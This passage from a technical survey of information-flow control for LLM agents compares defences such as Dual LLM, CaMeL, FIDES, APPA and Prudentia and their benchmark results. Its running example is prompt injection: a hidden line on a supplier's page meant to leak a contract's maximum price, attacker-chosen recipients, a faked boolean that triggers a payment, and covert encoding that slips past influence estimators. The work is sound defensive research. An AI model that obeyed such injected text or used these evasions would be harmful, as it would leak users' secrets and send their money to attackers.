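Under all these rules, a conversation's label can rise but never fall. Restrictions therefore build up until the agent can no longer do useful work, a problem called label creep.

The problem is older than AI agents. Under the high-water mark rule, which Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, a file that someone opened took the highest security level among everything that person had open. If someone writing a confidential report looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became confidential. Someone writing a top secret briefing could later make the dictionary top secret in the same way. Kairos's merged-label rule would have a similar effect on a shared memory file. One note written after reading the contract would restrict the file, and then every session that opened it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end state label explosion, in which every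 piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove a limit on how often a label can rise. In APPA, a label consists of a set of permitted readers, drawn from a set of people U, and one level from a set of trust levels T. The number of permitted readers plus the number of trust levels below the current one starts at no more than |U| + |T| − 1. Every rise removes a reader or lowers the trust level, so it reduces this total by at least one. The total cannot fall below zero, so the label can rise at most |U| + |T| − 1 times. With five people and two trust levels, the limit is six.

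The proof limits how many times a label can rise, but not how far it rises each time. Reading a single file that only the user may read removes four of the five permitted readers at once. If the monitor then blocks an email because its recipient is no longer a permitted reader, nothing else the agent reads can unblock it (Theorem 5). Even a memo from the company's lawyer approving the release would not help, because the label rules apply to it as they do to any other document. To send the email, the agent needs an explicit exception, or it must have kept the restricted file out of the main conversation.

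One restricted item can also limit other agents. In *SafeFlow* (2026), labels follow every message and retrieval between agents, and no explanation from a model can remove them. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls shared among five agents, without language models. An agent that received or relayed a restricted message kept the message's label from then on. The simulation measured the share of tool calls that introduced a restricted label or ran under one.

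When four of the 20 calls introduced restricted data, routing messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Dividing the work among more agents lowered the share, but in a fully connected group, going from five agents to 20 raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. No arrangement eliminated the problem. The shares probably overstate the harm, since a policy may still allow a call that runs under a restricted label.

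In tests of Flowsh with nobody to approve exceptions, the agent completed all 24 runs of tasks whose data was either all trusted or all public. When a task needed both untrusted and secret data, as the contract email does, the agent completed 6 of 27 runs. With a simulated approver who allowed every request that the attacker had not influenced, it completed 21 of the 27.

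## Acting on restricted data: isolation, narrow outputs and single-call approval

An agent can avoid label creep by keeping restricted data out of the conversation in which it plans. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed doing this with two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools, stores their results in variables and passes only the variables' names to the privileged model.

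In the contract example, the privileged model requests the contract and the supplier's web page, and receives the variable names `$contract` and `$page` in place of their text. It calls the quarantined model to list the delivery dates in `$contract`, and the controller stores the answer as `$dates`. The privileged model then requests an email to the supplier containing `$dates`, and the controller replaces the name with the stored text just before sending. The page's hidden instruction to mention the customer's maximum price never reaches the privileged model, which chooses the actions.

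In the ordinary agent loop, everything ended up at (U, H). With isolation, the planning conversation stays at (T, L), and `$dates` is at (T, H) because the query that produced it contained only the contract. The supplier is still not a permitted reader, so somebody must declassify the dates. Robust declassification allows this because the page did not influence the dates. If the quarantined model read both the contract and the page in one query, its summary would be at (U, H).

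Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. One coding mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

### When an attacker supplies a value

Suppose the user had asked the agent to find the supplier's address on the web page. The privileged model would delegate that step to the quarantined model, and an attacker who could edit the page could make that model return the attacker's address. The controller would then send the dates there. As Girrens and Wang point out, this kind of attack needs no malicious instruction, because the agent still carries out the steps the user intended.

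Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw and built CaMeL to address it. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. For this version of the example, the program might be:

```
contract = read_file("contract")
page = fetch_page(supplier_site)
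dates = query_quarantined_llm("List the delivery dates", contract)
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find the contact address", page)
send_email(recipient=address, body=dates)
```

CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from. It knows that `address` depends on the page, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the last line or asks the user to approve it. If the user typed the address, the recipient passes, and the remaining question is whether the supplier may read `dates`. (The leaks in CaMeL described earlier are faults in its label tracking, and a corrected interpreter could use the same design.)

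Willison also notes a privacy benefit. Extracting dates is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer might be able to do it. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never receive the contract.

The main limitation is that the privileged model plans without access to any results. This works for tasks that one fixed sequence of tool calls can solve whatever the data, which Costa and colleagues call data-independent. Emailing the delivery dates is one example. Asking the lawyer for advice only if the page announces a delay depends on the data, but a program can handle it with a branch. But if a user asks an agent to complete today's to-do list, the right program depends on what is on the list, which the model cannot access when it writes the program.

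### Hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES lets the planning model see more. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the conversation's label. If the part's label may flow to the conversation's label, the model sees that part. Otherwise, FIDES stores the part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The agent in the earlier password example could therefore see the transactions' amounts but not their subject lines.

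At the start of the contract task, the conversation is at (T, L), so FIDES puts both the contract and the page into variables. If the conversation were already at (U, L), FIDES would still hide the contract but would show the model the page, because reading it could not raise the conversation's label further.

The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading the variable's contents. The tool request and its arguments can then have different labels, so a policy for sending messages can require a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

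If the model needs the contents to decide what to do next, it can either inspect the variable, which puts the text into the conversation and raises the conversation's label, or send a question about the variable to a quarantined model. FIDES stores the quarantined model's answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the conversation's label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read.

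That answer is still hidden, so FIDES also offers narrow outputs. The planning model can require a boolean (true or false) or a choice from a closed list. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing anything outside a given format, enforces the requirement. Each label then becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), in which ℓ is the security label and μ is the output type. FIDES orders the types by how much information they can carry:

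bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

If the planning model's query is whether the supplier's page announces a delay, the yes-or-no answer has the label ((U, L), bool). A policy can let this answer influence a consequential action but block a free-text answer, labelled ((U, L), string), from doing so.

### Is one bit safe?

Costa and colleagues argue that a boolean limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit and is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. They are right about instructions, since a yes or no can't contain an order to email the maximum price. But the harm a boolean can do depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay the supplier €50,000 once its page says the goods have shipped. Anyone who can edit the page can falsely report the shipment, which changes the boolean to yes and triggers the payment.

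The type check shows only that the answer is one of the permitted values. Acting on the answer also requires deciding to believe the page on this question, which is an endorsement. APPA (Kravchenko et al.) treats narrow outputs this way. In APPA, the value stays untrusted unless the deployer has explicitly decided to trust it, because a model under attack may return a false value from the permitted set.

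The type also does not record how many answers an agent has received. For any join, x ⊔ x = x, so twenty booleans joined together still have the type bool, although they can carry twenty bits. Limiting the total would require a separate counter. Even a single bit can be too much if it reveals whether the company would accept the supplier's latest offer.

Garby and colleagues show how to build this kind of endorsement in LLMbda. The program first endorses a copy of the value, then checks whether the copy is on a fixed list. If so, it uses the trusted copy; otherwise, it keeps the untrusted original. Checking the untrusted value first would make the program-counter label untrusted, so an endorsement inside that branch would have no effect. This technique suits categories such as "urgent" or "general", but the banking tasks that Garby and colleagues tested need account numbers and amounts, which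 no short list can cover.

Costa and colleagues left constrained outputs out of their FIDES evaluation because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them. Their results therefore provide no evidence about how often such outputs help or how easily an attacker can change an answer.

### Branches that the agent can discard

APPA isolates data without assigning permanent roles to two models. When the agent needs to read something restricted, it forks a child branch, which is a copy of the conversation with its own label. When the child reads the supplier's page, its label becomes untrusted, but the parent's label does not change.

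The child inherits the parent's label because it inherits the parent's text. If the parent has already read the contract, the child's copy includes the maximum price, and a child that started at (T, L) could send it anywhere. Starting at (T, H) prevents this, but a confidentiality check may stop the child from fetching the supplier's page. The agent should therefore fork a branch for the page before it opens the contract.

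A branch can end in three ways:

- The agent abandons it, and the parent's conversation and label stay as they were.
- The child returns a value with its label, and the parent takes the join of that label and its own.
- The child returns a value that has passed a registered check or cleaning step, and the deployment's policy determines its label.

The check for narrow outputs is called `attest-schema`. The parent fixes the permitted format before the child reads anything. It may include booleans, numbers within a set range and choices from closed lists, but not free text. For the supplier's page, the format might have a yes-or-no field for a delay and a number of days from 0 to 90. Passing the check does not declassify or endorse these values, since even a number from 0 to 90 could encode part of a secret.

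Discarding a branch does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. APPA records these actions in a log that all branches share, so if a rule allows a message to be sent only once, a message sent from a discarded branch still counts toward that limit.

### Approving one exact call

None of these mechanisms makes the supplier a permitted reader of the delivery dates. When APPA blocks a call, it reports which registered steps could make the call acceptable, such as an approval or a transformation that removes the secret data. An approval applies to one exact call. For the contract email, the monitor shows an authority the full request, including the address and the text. The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model (a later section covers models that approve releases).

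If the authority approves, the monitor uses up the approval and sends the email in the same step. The agent cannot reuse the approval for a different recipient, a longer message or a second copy of the same email. The approval changes no labels, so the contract and the dates remain at (T, H). Another email with the same dates therefore needs a new approval, which gradual release would not require.

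Each authority has a mandate that defines in advance which kinds of exception it may grant. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even an attacker who controls all the text the model reads cannot obtain an exception outside these mandates (Corollary 7). An authority can still make a wrong decision within its mandate. For example, if the email includes the maximum price and the user approves it without noticing, APPA sends it.

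### Endorsing a text or approving each action

Approving every call separately can require many decisions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES and designed to reduce that number. It gives the planning model the conversation's current label and each tool's policy, so the model can avoid steps that would need approval. Before opening a hidden variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it plans to make next.

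The model can then open the variable with the user's endorsement of the text, which keeps the conversation trusted, or without it, after which each consequential call needs the user's approval. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If the agent only needs to summarise the email for the user, it can open the email without asking for endorsement.

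An endorsement is a larger decision than an approval, however, because it covers every later action that the text might cause, rather than one action that the user can see. The supplier's page in the running example contains a line that human visitors cannot see. A user who checked the page in a browser and endorsed it would also endorse that line.

Prudentia has no matching option to declassify secrets. The stated reason is that whether private information may be released depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve individual calls. Per-call approval is also the better choice for the contract, because the user can see whether the email contains only dates.

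The designers tested Prudentia on AgentDojo and compared it with FIDES and two versions of a plain agent. One version needed approval for every consequential call, while the other checked labels and needed approval only for calls that broke a policy. The results below are averages over five runs with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no human decision | Human decisions across all completed tasks |
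|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Plain agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Labels and hidden variables account for most of the reduction in human decisions here, and Prudentia's planning adds little. The planning made a larger difference with another model, o4-mini. Prudentia required 19.2 human decisions, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

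In WASP, an 84-case test of browser agents, attacks diverted the plain agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no human decisions. But the users' tasks were only to upvote or comment on a post, so Prudentia never had to read the untrusted text.

### Approval fatigue

These tests, run without human participants, counted the decisions a person would have to make and treated every decision as correct. Willison warned in his 2023 proposal that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, so approval was likely to fail as a security measure. CaMeL's developers also list user fatigue among its limitations.

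Asking less often should help, but the Prudentia results do not measure whether people make better decisions when asked 17 times instead of 48. The counts also come from runs without attacks. An agent that had read an injected instruction might keep attempting blocked calls, and each attempt could trigger another approval request.

Labels can also make each approval request more informative. A prompt could state that the email contains text from the confidential contract and that the supplier is not a permitted reader. This is more useful than just asking whether to send the email, but the user still has to read the message. The Prudentia paper leaves the interface to future work and warns that attackers may try to manipulate what the interface displays.

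### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and attack texts written with knowledge of the agent's tools. AgentDojo has no security labels, so they labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. The integrity labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear, and developers cannot expect such complete coverage in a real deployment.

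Policy checks reduced the number of successful injections from 152 to zero for the basic planner and from 21 to zero for FIDES. Hiding data therefore reduced the number of successful attacks, and the checks stopped the rest. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues considered misjudged. AgentDojo's own scoring gave 160 successful injections for the basic planner without checks and three for FIDES with them.

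Some exclusions are clearly right, such as calls that AgentDojo counted as successful although the policy had blocked them. Others are more debatable because the policy allowed the action, as with some chat messages that contained no links and broke no confidentiality rule. A result of zero therefore means that no attack broke the chosen policies, though attackers may still have influenced what the agent wrote.

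The checks stopped these attacks for both planners, so the main benefit of FIDES is that the agent can complete more tasks with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

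With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic planner. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allowed many tools to run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data in variables only made the work harder. GPT-4o often confused these variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead grew to 16 points.

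Some of the lost tasks will stay lost even with a better model. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment unless someone endorses the file or approves the payment.

### What endorsement adds in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues' agent can make such endorsements itself. Its planning model selects the values to endorse when it writes the program, before it reads any untrusted data. The agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on.

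This comparison involves different policies as well as different mechanisms, because the LLMbda agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can make exceptions. Results for another model help separate the effects. With MiMo-v2.5, the LLMbda agent completed 13 more runs than CaMeL with policies, and endorsement accounts for 5 of those 13. All these figures are uncertain because the 48 runs are three repetitions of only 16 tasks.

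The two attacks that succeeded in 1,296 runs did so because the agent's program endorsed the replaced payment file. The same kind of attack appeared in CaMeL's own evaluation, and CaMeL's threat model excludes it.

The total also includes many attacks that the checks did not have to stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the generated program would never use. The other 47 combinations account for 423 of the 1,296 runs, including the two failures. Even without its policy checks, CaMeL resisted the attack in all but five of 622 completed runs, so writing the program before reading any data is enough to stop almost all of these attacks.

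This protection broke in two of CaMeL's five failures, where the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the program did. Turning on the policy checks stopped every attack in the completed runs.

### APPA's tests and the choice of benchmark

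Kravchenko and colleagues did not use AgentDojo, partly because newer models resist its attacks without any defence. They report that GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injected instructions in 160 undefended office runs, or in another 60 runs covering five types of attack. GPT-4o had followed 31%. A defence that did nothing would therefore get a perfect score if tested on Luna with these attacks.

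This weakens AgentDojo as a test of defences for such models, and it makes the FIDES results weak evidence of how often current agents would fail unprotected. In the Kairos test, however, nearly half of the attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. A model that resists known attack texts may also fail against new ones, whereas a label check does not depend on the model detecting the attack.

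APPA's evaluation used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 company workflows designed by APPA's team. The researchers ran each task five times with every combination of three models and two system prompts, for a total of 1,320 runs with APPA's protection on. One of the prompts encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data. The FIDES columns show configurations that the researchers built with Microsoft's software. The ranges cover all models and prompts.

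| Benchmark | Measure | APPA | FIDES, labels and checks | FIDES, also hiding data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | Tasks completed | 64–77% | 56–74% | 24–74% |
| | Attacks succeeded | 0% | 0–31% | 0–25% |
| Bench-Corp | Tasks completed | 87–91% | 36–45% | 36–46% |
| | Attacks succeeded | 0% | 26–35% | 27–35% |

With APPA's protection off, 30% to 38% of Bench-Corp runs violated a security condition, so the attacks were strong enough to matter. But some of these violations did not involve an attacker. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a merger summary to a finance officer who is not allowed to read all of it. The 1,320 runs repeat 44 task designs, so the result is weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would provide.

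Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with FIDES depends heavily on configuration. Their FIDES policies omitted several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients, the required order of steps and messages that may go out only once. In a separate check with 30 authorised and 30 unauthorised deliveries, the FIDES configurations blocked all 60 because they did not specify who could read each record. APPA blocked every unauthorised delivery and completed 24 of the authorised ones. FIDES's design allows labels with sets of readers, so these results reflect the coarse policy more than a weakness in the mechanism.

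Removing parts of APPA shows more about what each mechanism does. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of Bench-Corp runs. It completed 56.5% without branches, and 35% when it could not suggest and carry out ways to resolve a blocked call. No attacks succeeded with either part removed. As with FIDES, the policy checks provided the security, and the other mechanisms let the agent do more work without breaking the rules.

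### Microsoft's implementations

Microsoft has put these ideas into several developer tools, including Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the framework from version 1.3.0. FIDES tracks labels, hides untrusted results in variables by default and offers a quarantined model without tools. When a call breaks a policy, FIDES can block it or ask a person to approve it. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES supports only Python, but a .NET version is planned.

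Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version of the technique for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch it on, and its built-in policies cover only some of GitHub's tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents to repositories can also attach labels to its results. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This can stop an agent that has read an attacker's public issue and a private file from posting the file's contents publicly.

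Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway that adds labels and policies to tools that lack them. In the gateway's example policy for Microsoft Teams, a chat app, a message goes through if the conversation is trusted or if everyone in the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the user sees who would gain access and decides whether to send it. This is the "either" policy from the contract example, with a request for approval in place of a refusal. An agent that had read only the contract could therefore post the maximum price to any channel without the user's approval.

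## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Under the conservative rule, once an agent has read the contract, even its answer to a question about the supplier's opening hours is as restricted as the contract. Several research groups have tried to give an output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, examined model calls in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the values inserted into prompts never reached the output. The model had ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request.

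### Searching for a smaller context

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) describes a procedure that wraps around an existing model. Let C be the set of retrieved documents, and let C|ℓ be the subset whose labels may flow to ℓ.

1. The system runs the model on the question and all of C, which gives a first answer y.
2. It joins all the documents' labels and then tries lower ones. For each candidate ℓ, it measures how likely the model finds y when it has only C|ℓ.
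3. If y is nearly as likely as before, the system accepts ℓ and tries labels below it. Otherwise it abandons that branch.
4. It picks one of the lowest accepted labels, runs the model again on C|ℓ, and returns the new answer with the label ℓ. It discards y.

The test in the third step uses perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

PP(y | C) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after the earlier ones. The system accepts ℓ if PP(y | C|ℓ) − PP(y | C) ≤ λ, for a tolerance λ that the developer sets.

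In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted page gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page gives about 8 million. The answer "8.4 million" is almost as likely from the trusted page alone as it is from both pages, so the system can write a trusted answer from that page.

If adding documents never made y less likely, the search would find every lowest acceptable label (Proposition 1). With real models, irrelevant text can make y less likely, so the search can miss a lower label. The search needs only one comparison when there are two labels, but the number of model calls can grow exponentially when there are many unordered labels.

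Siddiqui and colleagues also tried the search on a kNN-LM, a model that mixes its own next-word probabilities with probabilities from the closest matches in the retrieved documents. This version needs only one extra model call per query. As a baseline, they asked the model which documents it had used. The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Test | Search with documents in the prompt | Search with kNN-LM | Asking the model |
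|---|---|---|---|
| 64 questions, each with 14 separately labelled documents: found exactly the right labels | 86% / 86% | 53% / 58% | 2% / 13% |
| 647 news questions whose label could fall: lowered it | 57% / 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 20 agent conversations whose label could fall: lowered it | 85% / 95% | Not tested | 45% / 80% |

The first row is impressive because 14 documents have 16,384 subsets. But in the first two tests, the search started from the dataset's correct answer rather than one the model had written. The third test, which used the model's own answers, is the closest to real use but has only 20 relevant conversations.

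The search also sometimes dropped a document that the correct answer needed. In the news test, this happened in 23% of the cases where the smaller model's search lowered the label. The new answer could then be wrong, but its label was still correct because the model wrote the answer without that document.

### Masking before the model writes

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that call tools. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the step needs. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts, then masks every part of the conversation whose label isn't allowed to flow to the joined label. The model writes its next tool request from what remains. If the joined label violates the tool's policy, RTBAS prompts the user.

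One screener is a second language model that receives the conversation divided into numbered regions and lists the relevant ones. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it produces each new one. The agent first writes a preliminary message. A small open model then processes the conversation and that message, and a classifier uses the model's attention scores to predict which regions mattered. Zhong and colleagues trained the classifier on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and it was 81% accurate on test data.

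On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. It did not track one possible injection because the text containing it was labelled as the user's own. Under attack, the share of tasks completed fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. The drop was largest for chat tasks, with 22% and 33% completed, because many of them require the agent to act on content from an untrusted website. Both screeners roughly doubled the running time and the number of tokens.

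Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 privacy tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking. Asking the user about every tool call produced unnecessary questions in 11 tasks. The language-model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6. Each screener also failed to ask in 4 tasks where the right action would have released private data. These failures should leave the task unfinished without leaking the data, since RTBAS masks whatever its label leaves out.

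### What a second run guarantees

Both systems can tolerate a poor estimate of influence because the final output comes from a run that never received the dropped text. Suppose the user's question is at or below a fixed label ℓ, and two sets of documents, C₁ and C₂, agree on everything at or below ℓ. Then C₁|ℓ = C₂|ℓ, so the model receives the same input in both cases, and its answer has the same probability distribution. Changing the documents above ℓ therefore does not change this distribution, which is noninterference for a fixed ℓ.

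The proof does not depend on how the system chose ℓ, so it holds even if an injected instruction corrupted the screener's output. RTBAS leaves a marker in place of each masked message, so it also requires the two conversations to have the same number of masked messages in the same places. The published pseudocode passes the unmasked conversation to the model for its final reply to the user. This looks like a mistake, since the definitions require the masked version, but a developer who copied it would not have the guarantee for those replies.

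The guarantee disappears if a system keeps the first output and only lowers its label. Suppose the maximum price appears in both the contract and a secret memo, and the agent writes it in an email. An estimator tests each document by removing it while keeping the other. The model writes the same email both times, because the remaining document still contains the price. The estimator therefore counts neither document as an influence and labels the email public, even though it contains the price.

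Xu and colleagues proved that an input can decide the output even when removing it has no effect, when it receives little attention, or when its gradient is small (a gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input). The proofs are machine-checked in Lean. On calls with duplicated content, removing one input at a time scored between 54 and 69, where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

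Removing all the secret documents together avoids the duplication problem, but keeping the first output would still be unsafe. Suppose an injected instruction makes the model encode the price in a 100-token email by choosing between equally natural wordings. With the contract, every token has probability 1, so the perplexity is 1. Without it, each of k choices has probability one half and the other tokens still have probability 1, so the perplexity is 2^(k/100). Siddiqui and colleagues used λ = 0.2 in their agent test, which would allow k to reach 26. Those 26 choices could encode any whole-number price up to 67 million, in an email that passes as nearly independent of the contract. Their system discards this email and writes another without the contract.

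### What the choice of subset reveals

Even with a second run, the choice of ℓ can leak secret information, because the system makes that choice after examining all the documents. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a proposed price to the supplier, and the agent has the secret contract and the supplier's public price list. The first answer is the maximum price in the contract. If the list shows the same figure, the search finds that the list is sufficient, and the new answer gets a public label. If the figures differ, the answer stays secret and a confidentiality check blocks the email. The supplier can therefore tell whether the two prices match by whether the email arrives, and can change the list and try again.

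Each choice among n labels reveals at most log₂ n bits, by the counting argument for bit limits. This leak is an implicit flow, so noninterference covers it but explicit secrecy does not. Joining the labels of everything that affected the choice would stop the leak, but would also restore the conservative label that the search was meant to avoid.

A better remedy is to fix ℓ before reading anything. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if the system knows the output's destination in advance, it can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below the required label. They recommend the search for outputs whose use is still undecided, such as a stored answer that other people may later request. They compare their method to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once per security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level. In secure multi-execution,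 each level's output always comes from that level's run, so the choice of run never depends on secrets.

### Tracing influence after the fact

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates influence in finished runs. Its system, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations that persists between sessions. At each sink, it checks the tool call's arguments for exact matches to markers it planted in the sources, for strings that overlap with source text, and for similar meaning. It also compares the arguments with short sections of long documents.

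If these tests find nothing, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had been replaced by neutral text. This can detect a web page that changed which tool the agent chose, even if none of the page's words reached the tool. But NeuroTaint replaces only one source at a time, so two sources can mask each other when either alone would have led to the same call, as the contract and the memo did.

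Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source was supposed to influence the sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a detector based on FIDES.

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint errors | FIDES-based errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence: copied text | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Influence: part of a long document | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Influence: paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 7 | 11 |
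| Influence: through memory or another agent | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Influence: on the choice of action | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Influence: other cases | 13 | 1 | 9 |
| No influence: same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No influence: facts the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| No influence: other cases | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real influences and raised 16 false alarms, while the FIDES-based detector missed 92 and raised 106. NeuroTaint flagged every scenario in which the output only shared a topic with the source, so its similarity test seems unable to distinguish a shared topic from actual influence.

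The false alarms of the FIDES-based detector are a fair measure of over-labelling, but its misses are harder to interpret. A conservative system should not miss an influence if the source has the right label and that label survives in memory. The detector flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It also lost its labels between sessions, whereas Costa and colleagues' rules label every store a tool writes to. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how many flows FIDES would miss as designed.

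NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, so it can help an investigator find the page that led to a bad payment, but it cannot stop the payment. Using its verdicts to lower labels would be riskier, because each of the 13 misses would leave an output under-labelled.

### Labels for single memories

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating influence for each item an agent stores in memory. Suppose a session contains a user's preference labelled (T, L), a private email labelled (T, H) and a web excerpt labelled (U, L). Under a session-level rule, every memory from that session would be labelled (U, H), even a note of the user's preferred language.

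AgentKernel instead divides the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate memories and identifies which segments support each one. It then searches for the lowest labels that still support the memory, with a tolerance λ like the one in Siddiqui and colleagues' search. This lets the language preference stay at (T, L).

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that item-level labels give up some soundness to keep memories usable. Session-level labels miss nothing but make most memories unusable. With item-level labels, an attacker who blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted segments can cause a memory to be under-labelled. Zou and colleagues call this loss of soundness "bounded", but their security analysis gives no figure for it. As a fallback, they separately limit the files and servers that each tool may reach. That would not help if the under-labelled memory contained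 an attacker's account number and the agent were allowed to make payments.

The procedure as described does not include a second run. A second run would extract each memory again, using only the segments at or below its proposed label. A mistake about which segments support a memory would then damage the memory's content, but its label would still be correct as long as the segments' own labels were correct.

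### Amounts of influence

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing hard labels with soft ones that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. It also suggests measuring how the agent's actions change when inputs are removed or altered, and studying the model's internals to build a simpler substitute that ordinary information-flow control could track.

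*GIF* puts the first suggestion into practice. It considers small random changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, and estimates how much the next token reveals about those changes. It approximates the model by a linear channel with random noise, for which the amount in bits is

½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ)

Here A describes how strongly the output responds to the passage, τ is the variance of the changes, and I is the identity matrix. In a hiring example, a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

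If such numbers were true upper limits on what an output reveals about a secret, a policy could use them to guarantee a limit on total leakage. If each output leaked at most b bits of min-entropy, whatever had come before, k outputs would increase an outsider's chance of guessing the secret in one try by a factor of at most 2^(kb). As with narrow outputs, the policy would have to add the amounts instead of joining them.

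GIF's numbers do not support this guarantee. Its machine-checked proof covers small changes around the actual text, and replacing a price of €1 million with one of €2 million is not a small change in that sense. The numbers also measure information on average, which can be low for a release that occasionally reveals everything. For integrity, a threshold in bits is even harder to justify, because a single bit from a web page can trigger a payment.

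Attackers can also make the estimates worse. Xu and colleagues show that gradient measures contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token that the model produced. When p is 0.999, the factor is only 0.001. An injected instruction that makes the model almost certain to obey can therefore appear to have almost no influence. Even without an attack, p was above 0.99 for one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, an open model.

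Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. With its threshold set to miss about 1% of true flows, it removed 44–66% of the flows that a conservative rule would wrongly report. In an agent test, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels without letting an attack past the integrity policy. But the 1% is an average over calls that resemble the calibration data, and it does not apply to an attacker who finds a text that Sightline misses and sends it every time.

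These estimators are safer when used to screen text before the model writes, as in RTBAS, which masks the text they reject. If an estimator wrongly rejects text the model needed, the answer gets worse, but the masked text cannot reach the output under a lower label. The choice of what to mask can still leak information, and an attacker who can steer the estimator can influence that choice.

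## Models as labellers and as judges of release: measured errors

Every method of tracking influence starts from labels on the sources, and on a large shared drive a model is most likely to assign them. Developers also use models to label the tools an agent can call and to judge whether a message may leave the system. An error in a document's label affects everything computed from that document, and an error in a tool's label affects every call to that tool. A wrong judgment about a message affects only that message, but a model that approves a release declassifies text, often text that an attacker has influenced.

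### Labelling documents

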